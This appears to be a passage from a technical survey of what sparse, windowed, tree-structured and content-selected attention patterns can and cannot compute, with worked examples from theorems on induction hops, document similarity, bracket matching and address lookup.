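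We can infer little from these theorems about models of a practical size. Yun and colleagues' networks are very narrow, with two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, so they have to be deep. The largest part of the construction takes n/δ^(dn) layers for n tokens of d numbers each, where δ is the step size to which the network rounds its inputs. Eight tokens of one number each, rounded to steps of 0.1, would take 800 million layers. The corresponding construction for full attention takes just as many, so the theorem shows that sparse patterns can match full attention in principle, but it does not show that either network is usable. The theorem also covers only inputs of a fixed length, allows large errors on a tiny share of them, and does not establish whether training would find the right weights.

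In a small experiment, Yun and colleagues found that a short route between tokens is not always enough for high accuracy. They trained models to copy a sequence of 127 symbols, using two attention patterns that each removed 87 percent of the connections. In both patterns, two layers are enough to connect every pair of tokens. When each token attended to its neighbours and to further tokens at regular intervals, models with two layers reached 100 percent accuracy. When tokens attended to their neighbours and a relay, accuracy was only 29.7 percent with two layers and 83.6 percent with four, probably because a single relay has to carry nearly all the long-distance information.

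### Why a narrow window can add power

If a model has 12 layers and each attends only to a window of 512 earlier tokens, nothing more than 6,144 tokens back can affect the output. Li and Cotterell (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that window-only models at fixed precision recognise only languages in which the last few symbols determine whether a string belongs. For example, these models can check whether a string ends with "a" but not whether it starts with "a".

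Without position information, models in which every head can read all earlier tokens have the opposite weakness. They can check the start of a string but not the end. A model with both kinds of head can check both, and can also recognise strings that contain "ab". One head copies the previous symbol to each position, and another searches the whole string for a "b" whose previous symbol was "a".

If depth is unlimited, the best window contains one token. A head that reads only the previous token is the easiest kind to trace. It also avoids the ambiguity of a first-layer head that averages the previous two tokens, which gets the same result from "ab" as from "ba". But replacing a window of k tokens with one-token windows may take k layers instead of one.

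Li and Cotterell trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Models that combined full attention with a one-token window reached perfect accuracy on all six languages that they can recognise in theory. The same combination gave the lowest perplexity on a small collection of Wikipedia text, though Li and Cotterell describe that experiment as a sanity check. Position information can remove the theoretical advantage, but the two common encodings they tested did not compensate for the missing windows.

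Windows can also interfere with training. Models learn local patterns faster, which can keep the other branches of Native Sparse Attention from learning to use distant text, so Yuan and colleagues gave the window its own keys and values.

### Tasks that need every pair

Some tasks seem to require comparing every token with every other. In *Big Bird*, Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) proved that a sparse transformer combining windows, random connections and relay tokens can approximate any continuous sequence function. But they also found a task on which any similarly sparse pattern is at a great disadvantage.

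Given n vectors of length 1, the task is to find the vector furthest from each one. One full-attention layer can do this by using the negative of each vector as its query and the vector itself as its key. For the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the scores at the first position are −1, 0 and 1, so the head picks the third vector, which is the furthest from the first.

If a conjecture widely believed by computer scientists holds, a model with sparse attention, with about n connections per layer, needs nearly n layers to find the vector furthest from each of n vectors. The conjecture is that no algorithm can check whether n binary vectors include an orthogonal pair, meaning two with no 1 in the same place, in much less than n² steps. A model that finds the furthest vectors would almost solve this problem, because only n pairs would remain to be checked. Each layer takes roughly n steps,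 ignoring smaller factors, so a model with n^0.9 layers would take about n^1.9 steps, which the conjecture rules out.

Alman and Yu (2024) extend this reasoning from sparse patterns to every possible architecture in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*. Their task is to find the two most similar documents, or the two least similar. They represent each document as a list of 0s and 1s that records which keywords it contains. With the keywords "apple", "tree", "computer" and "ten", a document about ten apples on a tree becomes (1, 1, 0, 1).

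Alman and Yu proved that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method can always find the most similar pair among n items in n^1.99 steps, or n to any other power below 2. The hypothesis says roughly that no method for solving general logic puzzles with many yes-or-no variables is much faster than trying every combination. Finding an approximately most similar pair is just as hard. A very simple transformer, with a single soft-attention head and small networks before and after it, can decide whether any pair is more similar than a given threshold.

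These bounds concern the hardest inputs and very long ones, so a faster model could still find the right pair in most real collections of documents. They also don't apply to entmax or to the gated version of GPT-2, because both compute every query–key score before setting any weights to zero. Sparse attention intended for interpretability can therefore avoid these limits, but only by giving up most of the savings in computation.

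### Following a chain of references

Fixed patterns also have difficulty when one token points to another, which points to a third. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied this with a task based on induction heads. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last symbol is "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", so the answer after one hop is "b". The most recent "b" before that one was followed by "c", so the answer after two hops is "c".

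Full attention can follow k hops in far fewer than k layers when k is large. Once each position stores where one hop leads, the next layer can look up where the hop after that leads. Each further layer doubles the distance, to four hops and then eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, which is six layers for 16 hops.

Their trained models followed the same rule. On strings of 100 symbols, models with four layers handled up to 4 hops, those with five handled up to 8, and those with six handled up to 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate destinations, so a person could see the doubling even though the attention was soft.

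Sanford and colleagues proved that a pattern of windows and regularly spaced relay tokens loses this advantage. If the string is long enough compared with k, the model needs at least k layers to follow k hops, unless it is very wide or has so many connections that it does nearly as much work as full attention. For 16 hops, it needs at least 16 layers instead of six. Unlike the bounds for similar documents, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

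### Eight tokens in a binary tree

In a strict binary tree, each step merges neighbouring blocks in pairs, producing one summary per pair. With eight tokens, the first step produces four pairs, the second produces two halves, and the third combines the halves. Tokens 1 and 8 therefore can't interact until the third step, while full attention can connect them in one step. Sending the result back down the tree to every token takes another three steps. For 1,024 tokens, the tree needs 10 steps up and 1,023 merges, compared with more than a million connections in a layer of full attention.

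The more serious restriction is how much information the summaries may have to hold, since ten steps are not many for a modern model. Suppose the first half of the input consists of bits, the last token specifies one of their positions, and the model must output the bit there. One full-attention head can read that position directly. The tree finishes summarizing the first half before combining it with the last token, so the summary has to preserve every bit. This takes 4 bits for an input of eight tokens and 512 bits for 1,024. If the summary holds fewer, two different first halves must have the same summary, and the model will be wrong about one of them for some position. Most of the tree-based systems described earlier avoid this problem by letting some information bypass the tree.

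Other tasks suit a tree very well. In the pairwise method for finding the parity of a string, each summary is a single bit. Checking brackets of one type takes only two numbers per block, the count of unmatched closing brackets and the count of unmatched opening ones. To merge two blocks, the model cancels opening brackets in the left block against closing brackets in the right block and adds up what remains. For the string "(()(()))", the steps are:

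| Step | Blocks | Unmatched closing, opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "((", ")(", "()", "))" | 0, 2; 1, 1; 0, 0; 2, 0 |
| 2 | "(()(", "()))" | 0, 2; 2, 0 |
| 3 | "(()(()))" | 0, 0 |

The final zeros show that the string is balanced, and a person could check every merge. The first and last brackets match each other, but they don't have to meet before the third step because the counts keep all the relevant information about them.

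*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) uses the same bottom-up order in a proof about sentences generated by a grammar. The layers collapse groups of children into their parents, starting from the leaves. The proof replaces softmax with fixed masks and uses a separate attention head for each possible shape of tree, so it does not show that an ordinary model would learn this method.

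### Patterns chosen for each input

Models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 select which tokens to attend to for each input, so theorems about fixed patterns do not directly apply to them. A fixed pattern that meets Yun and colleagues' conditions has a route between every two tokens, whatever the input. A model that selects tokens by their content may drop one that the task requires. It could imitate a fixed pattern if it could select by position alone, but that ability has to be shown for each design. Cheng and colleagues' proof is harder still to apply, because it assumes that attention changes smoothly with the model's parameters, whereas the set of selected tokens changes abruptly.

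Proofs of what fixed attention patterns can't do don't carry over to models that select which tokens to read. These proofs can rely on inputs where the pattern has no short route between the important tokens, but a selecting model may find those tokens wherever they are. The choice of token can also carry information. If a head could base its choice on the entire input in any way, it could compute any yes-or-no function in one layer by reading one token for "yes" and another for "no". Pandey and colleagues' image classifiers did something similar when they recognised a class from background patches.

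Whether the bounds on total work apply depends on how the model selects tokens. DeepSeek's indexer scores every pair of tokens, so the total work is still quadratic and the bounds do not apply. Scoring blocks of a fixed size reduces the work only by a constant factor, so it is also quadratic. The bounds apply if each query follows a short path down a tree to a small leaf, as it can in Treeformer.

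*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for a single layer that summarises blocks and then selects some of them, much as Native Sparse Attention does. In the task, the layer must determine, for each position, whether the number there and an earlier number add up to a multiple of M. If M is 10, for example, a position holding a 3 requires a check for an earlier 7. One small full-attention head can do this. With block selection, the size of the layer, measured as heads times dimensions times bits of precision, has to grow at least in proportion to the block size. Intuitively, this is because the layer can't detect a 7 in a block unless the summary records which numbers the block contains. The result covers only one layer, so we can infer little from it about deep models.

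Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, proved a limit for sparse-attention models with several layers. The model must work out an address from information scattered through the input, then look up the bit stored there. This resembles reading many files to find which function causes a bug, then opening that function. In a small version, a table stores the bits 1, 0, 0 and 1 at addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the parities of two further blocks of bits give the address. If the blocks are 10 and 11, their parities are 1 and 0, so the address is 10 and the answer is 0.

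Full attention can solve this in two layers, one to find the address and one to look it up. Ding considered models in which each position selects the k highest-scoring tokens, where each score depends only on the two tokens involved. Ding's proof fixes most of the address bits at random, as Hahn's does for single-token attention. Many of the fixed bits happen to score high, and once they fill the k places, no lower-scoring token can be selected. Each selection then depends on only a few of the unfixed bits.

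For a table of N bits, an L-layer model does barely better than guessing on random inputs if k^(L−1) is well below N and each position's vector stores few bits. This holds even when k^L is far above N and every token can therefore reach the output, because the model must also find the address before its last lookup.

Ding suggests that this limit may help explain why open-weight models, most of which now use such selection, have fallen further behind closed ones since mid-2026. The theorem gives little support for this at current sizes. Ding also proves that two sparse layers can solve the task exactly if both k² and k times the number of bits per vector are at least 4N. With DeepSeek's k of 2,048 and an input of 131,072 bits, N is 65,536, so 128 bits per vector are enough. Large language models store thousands of numbers at each position and have dozens of layers, so the theorem doesn't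 show that they must fail at the task, though they may not learn the method.
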